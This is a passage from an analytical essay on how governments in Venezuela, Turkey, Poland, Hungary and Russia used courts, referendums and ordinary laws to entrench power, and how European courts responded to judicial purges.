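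Venezuela's government abused its control over foreign currency to limit the supply of newsprint. Newspapers needed official permission to get dollars for imported paper, and the government arbitrarily refused independent ones. By 2014 at least 37 newspapers had cut their circulation for lack of newsprint. If a newspaper changed its editorial line, officials would forgive its fines and grant it dollars. By Corrales's count, the share of newspapers that were privately owned and independent fell from 100 per cent in 1998 to 56 per cent in 2014. He admits that the classification takes some judgement, but the fall is too large to come from a few doubtful cases.

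Corrales uses elections to illustrate non-use of the law. He counted more than 45 types of irregularity over sixteen votes, including overspending by the ruling party and polling stations that stayed open too long. In April 2013 Maduro won the presidency by 235,000 votes, a margin of 1.5 points. The opposition asked the authorities to annul the vote or repeat it at some 5,700 polling tables. The electoral council refused, and the Supreme Tribunal, which had replaced the Supreme Court, dismissed the complaint. The rules against the alleged conduct remained law throughout.

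Non-use therefore depends on judges who will not enforce the law, and Venezuela's government had arranged for those nine years earlier.

### Twelve more judges

In May 2004 Venezuela's National Assembly passed a law that enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 judges to 32, adding two to each of its six chambers. The government's supporters said the judges had too much work. Human Rights Watch asked four sitting judges and one former judge about this claim for *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, and they agreed that only two or three chambers had trouble keeping up.

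The electoral chamber had the lightest workload in the tribunal. Two of its three judges were identified with the opposition, and they had recently ordered the electoral council to count disputed signatures on a petition for a vote to recall Chávez. Adding two judges would reverse that majority. The assembly could appoint them by a simple majority if three rounds of voting failed to produce a two-thirds majority. It also gave itself power to annul a judge's appointment by a simple majority if, for instance, the judge's "public attitude" harmed the tribunal's prestige. The constitution required a two-thirds vote to remove a judge, but the law avoided that requirement by calling the removal an annulment.

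The government's supporters had a grievance against the tribunal, which had declined to try four of the officers involved when soldiers and business leaders briefly overthrew Chávez in April 2002. *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior* (Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister, 2025) cites the 2004 law as a case where supporters justified court packing as a correction to a court already biased towards the other side.

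In passing this law, the governing coalition was less careful about legal form than Orbán ever was. The constitution required a two-thirds vote of the assembly to change legislation of this kind, but the coalition passed the law with a simple majority. According to Human Rights Watch, it also altered the text after the vote. The assembly filled the new seats on the tribunal in December 2004, too late to affect the recall vote, which Chávez had won in August with about 59 per cent. The government benefited later. Corrales cites a count in the newspaper *El Nacional* of 45,474 rulings by the tribunal since 2005, none against the government.

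### Losing a referendum and holding another

The 1999 constitution allowed a president one immediate re-election, so Chávez would have had to leave office in early 2013. In December 2007 he asked voters to change 69 articles of the constitution, grouped into two blocks. The proposals would have removed the limit on presidential re-election and ended the central bank's autonomy. They would also have cut the working day to six hours and extended social security to informal workers. Voters narrowly rejected both blocks, and Chávez accepted the result.

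The constitution did not allow Chávez to submit a rejected reform again during the same term. But it had a separate procedure for smaller changes, called an amendment, and the government used it to propose abolishing term limits again. This time the proposal covered governors, mayors and legislators as well as the president, which gave opposition officeholders a reason to support it. It passed in February 2009 with about 55 per cent of the vote. Other ideas from the rejected package came back as ordinary statutes. Laws passed in 2010, for instance, gave public money and legal powers to neighbourhood councils and communes, which often displaced elected mayors. Corrales notes that none of these laws required the councils to hold competitive elections.

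A government that can choose the procedure and timing of a vote can keep trying to remove a limit on its power until it wins, so the opposition has to win every vote to keep the limit.

### Turkey's package of 2010

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, the AKP, has roots in political Islam and has governed Turkey since 2002. In 2008 it amended the constitution to let women wear headscarves at universities. The Constitutional Court annulled the amendment because it conflicted with secularism, which the constitution declares unamendable. The court then came close to dissolving the party. The constitution was adopted in 1982, after a military coup, and many Turks who disliked the AKP agreed that it needed changing.

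In May 2010 the AKP won 336 votes in the 550-seat parliament for a package of 26 amendments. It needed 367 to pass them outright, but any amendment with at least 330 could go to a referendum. According to the Turkish Embassy in Washington's *The Constitutional Reform Package*, the Constitutional Court annulled parts of the package but refused to annul all of it. On 12 September, the thirtieth anniversary of the 1980 coup, 58 per cent of voters approved it on a turnout of 77 per cent.

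Most of the amendments were popular or at least hard to oppose. They strengthened protections for women, children and disabled people, extended collective bargaining, limited military courts, and let individuals complain to the Constitutional Court about violations of their rights. They also ended the immunity of the generals who had led the coup. Other amendments raised the number of Constitutional Court judges from 11 to 17 and enlarged the board that appoints and promotes ordinary judges from 7 members to 22. A year later, Hungary also added judges while introducing a right of individual complaint.

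### Why voters could not take one part without the other

Bundling means putting separate proposals to a single vote. A voter who wanted the new rights but not the new court could not vote for one and against the other. Voting no meant keeping the generals' immunity, and some AKP politicians called people who planned to vote no supporters of coups.

An invented electorate of 100 people shows what bundling can do.

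| Voters | Rights reforms | Larger court | Which matters more to them | Vote on the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | For | For | Either | Yes |
| 25 | For | Against | Rights | Yes |
| 15 | For | Against | Court | No |
| 25 | Against | Against | Either | No |

If these people voted on each question separately, the rights reforms would pass by 75 to 25 and the larger court would lose by 65 to 35. As a package, both pass by 60 to 40, because the 25 people in the second row dislike the court plan but not enough to give up the rights. Bundling would fail if most people hated one of the measures intensely, so it works best for changes that seem technical, as the size of a court does to most people.

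*Turkey Packs the Court*, an essay in the New York Review of Books, argued that this had happened in Turkey, and compared the plan to Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to enlarge the US Supreme Court. It cited a Venice Commission guideline that voters should not have to decide several questions at once unless the questions are intrinsically linked.

The Middle East Research and Information Project's *Unpacking Turkey's Court-Packing Referendum* (2010), published two months after the vote, called the charge of court packing largely baseless. Parliament had voted on each amendment separately, and one that would have made it harder to ban political parties had failed there. Turkish newspapers had debated the court plan more than anything else in the package. Many religious and Kurdish voters had seen judges close their parties and would probably have supported the court plan on its own. The limits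 on military courts might have lost in a separate referendum, because nationalists wanted the army to keep its powers in the Kurdish provinces. On this account, putting all the amendments to a single vote may have saved the liberal ones.

MERIP also pointed out that the court's four existing alternate judges became full members, so at first there were only two new places to fill. The president had previously appointed every judge from lists that other institutions supplied, and parliament would now choose three of the seventeen. This reduced the president's share, but he was a founding member of the AKP, which had a majority in parliament, so the same party would be choosing either way.

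We can't know how Turks would have voted on the court amendments alone. The "intrinsic link" test is also hard to apply. The government could say that every amendment undid part of a constitution written under military rule, and much of the package did resemble a 2007 draft constitution that liberals had praised. Any new constitution is also a bundle. Venezuelans in 1999 had to accept or reject 350 articles together, including a longer list of rights, the abolition of the Senate and a stronger president. Corrales found the same pattern in Venezuela's ordinary laws, which often combined a clause that strengthened the executive with others that benefited citizens, giving them a reason to support the whole law.

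The change to the judges' board is better evidence about the package than the change to the court's size. MERIP had praised the board's reform because judges and prosecutors across the country would elect many of its members, which would end the hold of a small judicial elite. The government abolished those elections seven years later, in its next referendum.

### The executive presidency of 2017

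In July 2016 part of the Turkish army attempted a coup and failed. Within a day the judges' board suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, and a few days later the government declared a state of emergency. In January 2017 parliament approved an eighteen-article constitutional amendment, again with enough votes to send it to a referendum but too few to adopt it without one.

The changes abolished the office of prime minister. They let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval, issue decrees, lead a political party while in office, and call early elections for both parliament and the presidency. They cut the judges' board to thirteen members, including the justice minister as chair, four members chosen by the president and seven by parliament. The first article of *Law No. 6771 Amending the Constitution* (2017), in the English text published by the Venice Commission,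 adds "and impartial" to the description of the courts as independent.

The government's main argument for an executive presidency was that Turkey had elected its president directly since 2014 and could not be run by two leaders who each had a mandate. Many democracies have executive presidents, and the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017) accepted that the choice was "not objectionable as such". It objected to how few checks the president would face, and the Council of Europe's summary of the opinion called the plan a "dangerous step backwards" and warned of a "personal regime". The Turkish Ministry of Justice replied in a press release (2017) that the rapporteurs had sent out their draft only five days after visiting Turkey and had relied on people hostile to the country. The complaint about haste was fair, but it did not address the objection about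 checks.

The procedure was already worse than in 2010. Members of parliament had broken the rule requiring them to vote in secret, and eleven members were in custody at the time. The Venice Commission considered the breach of secrecy a serious flaw because it cast doubt on whether members had voted freely.

On 16 April 2017 about 51 per cent of voters approved the changes and 49 per cent rejected them, a margin of roughly 1.4 million votes. That day the national election board decided to accept ballot papers without an official stamp, although the election law made them invalid. ODIHR's election monitors found that the decision contradicted the law. The opposition claimed that the number of unstamped papers exceeded the margin, but nobody counted them separately.

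### When the governments stopped keeping to the form

The turning point in Venezuela came in December 2015, when the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, a two-thirds majority that could have removed judges or called a constituent assembly. The outgoing assembly then appointed thirteen new judges to the Supreme Tribunal. The tribunal suspended the election of several members from one state, which took away the opposition's two-thirds majority. When the new assembly seated three of them anyway, the tribunal held it in contempt and declared its acts void.

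A court ruling still backed each of these steps. In March 2017 the tribunal went further and announced that it would exercise the National Assembly's powers. Maduro's attorney general called this a break in the constitutional order, and the tribunal withdrew the main part of the ruling within days. In May, Maduro called a new constituent assembly. Chávez had held a referendum before electing his, though the old constitution did not mention such a body. Maduro held none, and cited articles of the 1999 constitution that let a president initiate an assembly. A post on ICONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, argues that those articles were part of the problem because they put such an assembly beyond any constitutional control. Maduro's assembly sat for more than three years without producing a constitution. It served as a second legislature, and called and supervised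 the 2018 election that kept him in office.

By the July 2024 presidential election, the government kept up little appearance of legality. The electoral council declared Maduro re-elected without publishing results for each polling station. The opposition had collected printed tallies from more than four fifths of the voting machines, and they showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. The Supreme Tribunal upheld Maduro's victory.

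Corrales explained the hardening in 2015, before most of it happened. Chávez won 63 per cent of the vote in 2006 and 55 per cent in 2012, and Maduro won 51 per cent in 2013. A ruling party that can win elections has little reason to break the rules openly, but it has more reason as it loses voters. Corrales also stressed that neighbouring governments had stayed silent in return for subsidised oil. His forecast held for Venezuela, but falling support does not always lead a government to break the rules openly. Orbán's government left office after it lost its voters.

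Turkey has no single date of this kind. The emergency decrees of 2016 had a constitutional basis, and the election board's decision on unstamped ballots can be described as a misreading of the law. The clearest breach came in November 2023. The constitution makes the Constitutional Court's judgments binding on everyone, but the Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal appeals, refused to carry out a judgment in favour of an imprisoned member of parliament, Can Atalay, and filed a criminal complaint against the judges who had voted for it. Turkey has since combined such refusals with attention to procedure, including in its prosecutions of opposition politicians.

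### Late 2026

American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The Supreme Tribunal told her to take over but did not declare the presidency vacant, which would have required an election within thirty days. In late October she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). According to the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa (2026), she also told the security forces not to detain anyone without a judge's order, while complaints of arbitrary arrests continued. The 1999 constitution already prohibits arrests without a judge's order unless the police catch someone in the act, so she was telling officials to start applying existing law.

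Mann (2026), in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, reported in November that Rodríguez had told *The New Yorker* she did not know whether she would run. According to Torrealba (2026), her brother Jorge, who presides over the National Assembly, received her there on 1 December with a speech about structural changes to the country.

Erdoğan remains president of Turkey, where the constitution allows a president two terms. He won elections in 2014, 2018 and 2023, but the election board accepted that the 2017 constitutional changes had restarted the count, so he is now serving his second. He may run once more if parliament calls an early election during this term. In September 2026 an adviser, Mehmet Uçum, predicted an election on 16 April 2028, about a month ahead of schedule and on the anniversary of the 2017 referendum. Calling an early election takes 360 of the 600 votes in parliament,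 which the AKP and its nationalist ally do not have (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 1 October Erdoğan also renewed his call for an entirely new constitution, and told parliament that its political diversity made this perhaps the ideal time, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

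## When did courts find a clear breach, and what did the ruling change?

Poland's Law and Justice party had a smaller share of seats than Orbán's party and no way to amend the constitution by referendum without parliament. In October 2015 it won 37.5 per cent of the vote and a majority of five seats in the Sejm, the lower house, where changing the constitution takes a two-thirds vote. Its candidate, Andrzej Duda, was already president, so the party could pass any ordinary statute, but it could not change the constitution those statutes had to respect. Its government, which lasted until 2023, gave courts more chances than Orbán's did to find a clear breach, meaning an act that a neutral observer can match to one specific broken rule.

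### Five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which can annul statutes, has fifteen judges elected by the Sejm for nine-year terms. Five of those terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November and two in December. The outgoing centrist majority made the first wrong move by choosing successors for all five on 8 October, shortly before the election, although the December seats would certainly fall vacant in the next parliament's term.

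The new Sejm first met on 12 November. On 25 November it resolved that the old Sejm's election of five judges had no legal force, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. Duda had refused to swear in the first five, but he began swearing in the new ones that night. The next morning the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm could fill the three November seats but not the two December ones. Under that ruling, two of the new judges had valid seats, and the other three had been elected to seats that belonged to judges the old Sejm had chosen.

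Sadurski argues in *How Democracy Dies (in Poland)* that the Sejm and President Duda both broke the constitution. The constitution lists every way a judge's term can end, and a vote of the Sejm is not one of them. It also gives the president no part in choosing the judges, so Duda had no power to refuse to swear them in.

The Polish government's *White Paper on the Reform of the Polish Judiciary* (2018) replies that the old Sejm had voted "in the dark". The constitution doesn't fix the day a Sejm's term ends. The president may call the new Sejm to its first sitting on any day in the month after an election. So on 8 October nobody could know which parliament would be in office on 6 November. The White Paper also points out that the Tribunal had ruled only on the statute behind the October elections. When somebody challenged the Sejm's resolutions themselves, the Tribunal closed the case because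 it had no jurisdiction.

The point about jurisdiction is accurate, so no Polish court ever annulled the resolutions. The argument about uncertainty is weaker, because the Tribunal had upheld the old Sejm's right to fill the November seats, and its judgments bind the government. The new majority also elected its judges the day before that ruling, though it could have waited a few hours to learn which seats were free.

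### Judgments that the government did not print

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, gave the three disputed judges offices and salaries but no cases, which left twelve judges at work. On 22 December 2015 parliament passed a statute requiring at least thirteen judges, up from nine, to sit when the Tribunal reviewed a law in the abstract. The Tribunal could then review new laws only if Rzepliński seated the disputed judges or Duda swore in the ones he had refused. The statute also required a two-thirds majority for judgments and made the Tribunal hear cases in the order they had arrived, so challenges to new legislation had to wait behind older cases.

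The government argued that the Tribunal had to follow the new rules even while deciding whether they were constitutional. The Tribunal applied the constitution directly instead and annulled the statute on 9 March 2016.

Article 190 of the constitution requires the government to publish the Tribunal's judgments immediately, and they take effect on publication. The government refused to publish this one, claiming that the Tribunal, in making it, had broken the same statute that the judgment annulled. It also withheld dozens of others for months. After a new law in July 2016 it published most of them, but not the March judgment or two later ones on the rules governing the Tribunal.

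The government's failure to publish three of the Tribunal's judgments is the nearest thing to a clear breach in the Polish case. The one rule that applies leaves the government no discretion, and Sadurski compares its role to that of a printing press. The White Paper defends the failure on the grounds that parliament had since repealed the statutes concerned, so publication would have had no effect. That was true by 2018, but in March 2016 the annulled statute was still in force. Prosecutors declined to investigate, reasoning that the government had wanted to keep unlawful judgments out of official circulation. The government published the three judgments in June 2018, with a note that the Tribunal had issued them in breach of the law.

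Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016. The Tribunal had a vice-president, as the constitution provides, but parliament had just created the post of acting president. Duda gave it to Julia Przyłębska, one of the two judges whose election nobody disputed. She admitted the three disputed judges to the bench and to the assembly that nominates the Tribunal's president. Eight judges refused to vote, the assembly nominated her, and Duda appointed her the next day.

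Law and Justice now had a majority on the Tribunal, and the rules that had hampered the court disappeared. The statutes of late 2016 left out the larger bench, the two-thirds majority and the fixed order of cases, and largely restored the procedure the party had inherited. If the party had believed that the three rules improved constitutional review, it would have had no reason to drop them then.

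In October 2017 the Tribunal ruled that anyone whom the Sejm had elected and the president had sworn in could hear cases. Two of the disputed judges sat on the panel, and one presided. From then on, the highest authority on the Polish constitution said that nobody had breached it. Anyone who disagreed first had to argue that the Tribunal was improperly composed.

### Who chose the judges and when they retired

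Poland's National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges for every court except the Constitutional Tribunal. Fifteen of its twenty-five members must be "chosen from amongst" the judges of the various courts, for four-year terms. Judges had always chosen these members, but a law of December 2017 gave that power to the Sejm and ended the sitting members' terms early.

The White Paper's defence of the new method is respectable. The constitution does not specify who chooses the Council's fifteen judicial members. Spain's parliament has elected the judicial members of the equivalent body since 1985, and in Germany politicians dominate many of the committees that select judges. Poland's old procedure had also favoured the senior courts, giving district judges one seat although they made up more than two thirds of the profession. Sadurski reads the constitution as requiring election by fellow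 judges, but he infers this from the Council's purpose and the article's structure, and a neutral observer might hesitate to accept it.

The government stressed that judges still held 17 of the 25 seats on Poland's National Council of the Judiciary. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, objected that parliament had selected 21 of the 25 members. Both counts are right, because the 15 judges whom the Sejm now elected count towards both totals, and the 21 also includes six members of parliament.

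Ending the old terms early was harder to defend, because the constitution fixes them at four years. The government relied on a June 2017 judgment by the Tribunal, by then under Przyłębska, that the members' separate terms should have been a single joint term. The government also said that thirteen of the fifteen terms had run out or soon would. Jan Grzęda, an administrative judge, held one of the other two and had almost two years left. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated his rights by giving him no way to contest his removal in court.

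The White Paper openly states that a two-thirds majority for amending the constitution was unrealistic, so "it was necessary to carry out the reform by different means". The government proceeded by statute instead, and Sadurski calls such statutes de facto amendments.

Another law of December 2017 lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and applied it to judges already in office. Those aged 65 or over had to leave on 4 July 2018 unless the president let them stay. He needed no criteria and gave no reasons, and nobody could appeal his decision. The European Commission (2018) had asked Poland in December 2017 to spare sitting judges and remove the president's discretion. Parliament passed four amending laws over the following months, but the new age still applied to sitting judges in July.

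The International Commission of Jurists' *Poland* (2018) counted 27 forced retirements in a court of 72 judges. Among those forced out was the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term under one article of the constitution ran until April 2020. Gera and Scislowska, reporting for the Associated Press, described a crowd outside the court that accused the government of violating the constitution by forcing her and her colleagues out. The government relied on another article, which lets parliament set the age at which judges retire. The two articles conflict, but a crowd can rally around the one on Gersdorf's term because it protected a particular person until a known date.

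The measures also reinforced one another. The government raised the number of Supreme Court judges to 120, and the new Council would propose people for the added seats as well as the vacated ones. *Between Fear and Hope* (2019), a review of Sadurski's later book on Poland, quotes his example of a safeguard in one law that another law weakens. The justice minister could dismiss the presidents of the lower courts, but the Council could stop him by a two-thirds vote. The White Paper presented this as a real safeguard because the judges on the Council had enough votes to use it. The Council had 25 members, 17 of them judges, so if everyone voted and no politician joined them, all 17 judges would have to agree to block a dismissal, and the Sejm had chosen 15 of them.

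### Legal form as a claim

Dixon and Landau described Poland's government as passing ordinary laws and disregarding informal norms. Sadurski thinks this kind of description is too mild. He argues that the government repeatedly broke the written constitution, and that it kept to formal legality except where that would have meant giving up too much. It never admitted a breach, and said that its own interpretation was as good as that of the opposition, the Supreme Court or the Venice Commission. The legality of its acts was therefore partly just the government's own claim. Sadurski thinks the main damage is that Polish politicians no longer agree on what would count as a violation.

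Gardbaum is more cautious in *The Counter-Playbook*, describing the capture of the Tribunal as a roughly equal mixture of formal legality, doubtful lawfulness and "seeming outright illegality". That summary seems better, because the refusal to publish judgments has no plausible legal defence, while the new way of choosing the Council has a fairly good one. Sadurski, a committed opponent of the government, tends to group the two together.

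Still, his objection matters for the idea of autocratic legalism. Hungary's government changed the constitution first and then obeyed it, so critics had to argue that the changes violated constitutional principles. In Poland, critics could often argue that the government had broken the law. Sadurski couldn't decide which was worse, because the Hungarian changes were harder for a later government to undo, but the Polish breaches did more harm to the principle that a constitution binds the people in power.

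A breach of legality also needs a court to declare it. Sadurski admits that the system's designers made this easy to prevent, because they gave the Constitutional Tribunal's fifteen judges a near-monopoly on constitutional review and left some ten thousand ordinary judges unaccustomed to it. After the Tribunal lost its independence, the independent courts that could still rule on breaches were all outside Poland.

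### Four European rulings

The EU's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, hears complaints from the European Commission that a member state has broken EU law. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe and hears complaints from people and companies that a state has violated their rights. Neither court can annul a national statute.

| Ruling | Rule found broken | From filing to judgment | Direct result |
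|---|---|---|---|
| *Commission v Hungary*, Luxembourg, 2012 | Ban on age discrimination at work | 5 months | Return to work or compensation |
| *Baka v. Hungary*, Strasbourg, 2016 | Access to a court; freedom of expression | 4 years 3 months | €70,000, plus costs |
| *Commission v Poland*, Luxembourg, 2019 | Judicial independence; protection of judges from removal | Under 9 months | Judges back in their posts |
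| *Xero Flor v. Poland*, Strasbourg, 2021 | Right to a tribunal established by law and to a reasoned decision | Over 3 years | About €3,400 in costs |

When Hungary cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, it removed more than 200 of them, including a quarter of the Supreme Court. The European Commission challenged the cut only as age discrimination, under a directive on equal treatment in employment, though it could have challenged it as a threat to judicial independence. The Court of Justice agreed that the change was too abrupt. Hungary then passed a law that lowered the age to 65 over ten years and let the retired judges return. Those who had run courts got those posts back only if they were still vacant, and the new National Judicial Office had already filled many. *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis* (2020) concludes that the Commission formally won the case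 but that the judgment did nothing for the independence of Hungarian courts as a whole.

By 2018 the Commission had a better rule to rely on. Article 19 of the EU treaty obliges member states to provide effective legal protection wherever EU law applies. Earlier that year, in a dispute about Portuguese judges' pay, the Court had held that under this rule any national court that may rule on EU law must be independent. The Commission brought its case on that basis on 2 October, three months after the Polish retirements.

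Poland told the Court of Justice of the European Union that it was aligning judges' retirement age with the general one and improving the age balance of its Supreme Court. In *Commission v Poland* (2019), the Court doubted that these were the real aims. Its press release, *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges* (2019), lists the reasons for doubt: the official memorandum that accompanied the bill, the president's new discretion, and the fact that the measure affected almost a third of the Supreme Court's judges, including its First President. The Polish government had written in its White Paper that another purpose of earlier retirement was to "get rid of the judges who collaborated with the communist regime". An age limit of 65 is poorly suited to that purpose because it removes judges whether or not they collaborated.

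Poland also pointed to other countries with similar rules, much as the White Paper had. The Court answered that possible defects in other states' laws could not justify an infringement by Poland.

The decisive step against Poland was an order that the Court's vice-president issued on 19 October 2018, long before the judgment. It required Poland to suspend the retirement rules, keep the judges in their posts and appoint nobody in their place. Poland's parliament repealed the rules in November. The Court had ruled sooner after filing in the Hungarian case, but it had not ordered Hungary to hold the judges' posts in the meantime.

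Gersdorf served out her term, but the enlarged court, its new chambers and the new Council remained because the case had not been about them. When her term ended in 2020, Duda chose Małgorzata Manowska to succeed her. Manowska had joined the Supreme Court in 2018 on the new Council's nomination.

In 2009, Hungary's parliament elected András Baka to a six-year term as president of the Supreme Court. He had previously been a judge at the European Court of Human Rights for seventeen years. As president, he publicly criticised several of Orbán's judicial reforms, including the change to judges' retirement age. The transitional provisions of the new constitution ended his term on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. A new rule also required candidates for the presidency to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and his years at the European Court did not count.

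Because the constitution itself had removed András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, no Hungarian court could review the removal. The Strasbourg court held that this denied him access to a court. It also inferred from the order of events that Hungary had dismissed him for his criticism, which violated his freedom of expression. The ruling shows that an external court can find a breach even when a measure has full constitutional rank and the domestic procedure is flawless. But by then, his original term would have ended a year earlier. He received money, and his successor stayed in office. In 2022 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments, was still pressing Hungary for safeguards against a repetition.

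The dispute over the Polish Tribunal reached Strasbourg through Xero Flor, a company that grows turf. The company wanted more compensation for damage wild animals had done to its land, and it complained to the Tribunal that the rules limiting its claim were unconstitutional. A panel that included Mariusz Muszyński, one of the three disputed judges, closed the case in 2017. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court held that the panel was not a "tribunal established by law" because the Sejm had elected Muszyński to a seat that was already filled. The court relied largely on the Tribunal's own rulings of December 2015.

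An independent court found a clear breach five and a half years after the event. The Tribunal responded in November 2021 by ruling that the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights could not apply to it. Muszyński stayed in office until his nine-year term ended in December 2024.

### One measure at a time

All four cases began with a person, a company or the Commission complaining about a particular act. Courts ordinarily work this way, and it limits what a ruling can address. The judges in Luxembourg could say that the retirement rule was unlawful and that suspending it would remedy the problem. But GRECO's objection to the Supreme Court law was that a Council chosen by parliament would propose replacements for the people the law removed, and no single order could have answered that.

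Courts can take account of combined effects to some extent. In the 2019 judgment, the Luxembourg court treated the president's discretion as evidence about the purpose of the retirement age. It went further that November, in answer to Polish judges who had asked whether the Supreme Court's new Disciplinary Chamber was independent. It said that features such as the Council's role in appointments and the chamber's unusual autonomy might each be acceptable alone, but together could give people reason to doubt the chamber's independence. Poland's Supreme Court concluded from this that the chamber was not a proper court. The chamber kept working, and in October 2021 the Luxembourg court began fining Poland a million euros a day for failing to suspend it. Parliament replaced it in 2022 with another chamber for disciplinary cases.

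But that reasoning considered the combined features of only one chamber. The EU's procedure for assessing a whole state is political. Under Article 7 of its treaty, governments can suspend a member's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of the rule of law. The Commission started this procedure against Poland in December 2017, but every other government must agree before any sanction, and Hungary promised to vote against. The governments had still not voted when Law and Justice left office in December 2023, and by then the party's majority in the Sejm had elected all fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal.

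## How are ordinary laws turned against opponents?

A government can often ruin a newspaper or a rival without passing a new law, whereas enlarging a court or rewriting a constitution takes votes in parliament. Varol describes five kinds of ordinary law that incumbents use against opponents: libel law, criminal law on matters such as tax, surveillance law, election law and judicial review. Democracies have all five, generally for good reasons. His examples date from before 2015, and some of the rules have changed since.

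### Libel suits

Democracies let people, including politicians, sue over false statements that damage their reputation. A politician who routinely sues critics can deter criticism without winning, because defendants spend money and time on a long lawsuit whatever the verdict, and other critics see this. While Erdoğan was prime minister, he sued perhaps hundreds of people for insulting him, including a student theatre troupe and a British teacher who had made a collage with Erdoğan's head on a dog.

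Censorship can backfire in a way that lawsuits seldom do. In 2011 Turkish authorities seized an unpublished book about an Islamist movement's influence in the police. The text appeared online, and more than 100,000 people downloaded it in one day.

In Singapore, libel suits can keep opponents out of office, because the country bars people with undischarged bankruptcies from public office. Between 1971 and 1993, eleven opposition leaders became ineligible when they declared bankruptcy after lawsuits against them.

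Singapore's libel and bankruptcy rules look unremarkable when taken separately. Other countries also keep bankrupts out of office. Singapore doesn't require public officials who sue to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, as the United States does, but many democracies don't either, and Australian law puts much of the burden of proof on the speaker. Varol cites Tushnet's finding that only one of Singapore's restrictions on speech, higher damages when the injured person is a public official, may lack a counterpart in constitutional states. The government's critics therefore have to object to how the libel and bankruptcy rules work together, and to how often ministers sue.

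### Tax and fraud cases

Governments can use tax law against wealthy opponents, and few people would argue that a rich man who enters politics should be exempt from it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the Russian oil company Yukos, funded opposition parties and media critical of the Kremlin. In April 2003 he confirmed that he would leave business and go into politics. Within months prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and fraud, and he received eight years in prison. A second trial, for embezzlement, added six years in 2010. Putin pardoned him in December 2013, shortly before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics.

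Khodorkovsky complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Russia had violated his rights in the way it detained him but did not find enough evidence that the prosecution was political. The judges reasoned that serious charges are not improper just because a defendant's enemies may well benefit from his imprisonment.

That rule is sensible, because otherwise any politician could escape trial by pointing to his rivals. But it also makes abuse very hard to prove when the defendant may well be guilty, and Varol stresses that prosecutors in such cases often have enough evidence. The better complaint is that prosecutors charged Khodorkovsky and left alone other businessmen with similar histories. Testing that complaint would require investigating the businessmen who were not charged, which a court trying one man does not do.

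### Financial surveillance

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, once blacklisted Russia. To get off the list, Russia had to set up a financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses data on suspicious payments. The Task Force recommends that every country have one. It later praised Russia's unit as "exemplary", and in July 2013 Russia took over the Task Force's presidency.

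Varol describes the same unit as Putin's personal surveillance service. KGB veterans staffed it, and it collected financial information that the state could use to blackmail, discredit or prosecute his opponents. The evidence is thinner here than for libel or tax cases, since Varol relies mainly on one magazine article by two scholars, Clifford Gaddy and William Partlett. This is partly because such abuse is hard to document. An honest unit would gather the same data from the same banks, and the abuse happens later, when an official quietly passes on a file. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, not over misuse of the unit.

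### Who may vote and who may stand

Before Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, Robert Mugabe's government required people in the towns, many of whom opposed him, to prove where they lived before they could register to vote. Utility bills are a common proof of address, but thousands of people had none because they lived with friends or relatives, or had no electricity or running water. Asking voters for proof of address is normal, so the rule's critics had to show which voters lacked the documents and that the government knew it.

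Election law can also keep parties out of parliament. With some exceptions, Germany gives no list seats to parties with less than 5 per cent of the vote, to avoid a parliament of many tiny parties. Turkey adopted a 10 per cent threshold in the early 1980s, after two decades of weak coalitions. In 2002, nearly half of Turkish voters chose parties that fell below it, and Erdoğan's AKP won almost two thirds of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the threshold in 2008.

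The AKP had not written this rule. It was a new party in 2002, when the threshold kept all three parties of the outgoing government out of parliament. The AKP then left the threshold in place until parliament lowered it to 7 per cent in 2022. A government that keeps a favourable rule in this way takes no action that anyone can challenge.

In 2005, under American pressure, Hosni Mubarak allowed more than one candidate to run for president of Egypt, but with a cruder restriction. A party could nominate a candidate only if it was at least five years old and held 5 per cent of the seats in each chamber of parliament, and only Mubarak's own party qualified. He waived the condition for the first election. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, praised the reform as a step towards full democracy.

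Rules on foreign money can be used against opponents in a similar way. The United States has banned foreign nationals from contributing to political campaigns since 1966. A 2012 Russian law required non-governmental groups to register as "foreign agents" if they received foreign funding and engaged in "political activities". Officials then audited Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Russian human rights group Memorial, among others. Putin said the audits checked whether the groups were obeying the law. The two countries' rules have the same stated purpose, but the American ban applies to money for elections, while "political activities" can cover most of what a human rights group does.

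### Courts that sometimes rule against the government

Putin also gave federal courts the power to strike down regional laws that conflicted with the constitution, as federal courts in the United States can. Judges annulled thousands of them, which left regional governments less able to check him. The chairman of the Constitutional Court, Valery Zorkin, was known for his independence because in 1993 his court had ruled against President Boris Yeltsin's decree dissolving parliament. Years later the court upheld a law letting the president appoint regional governors, reasoning that Russia needed a strong executive during a fragile transition.

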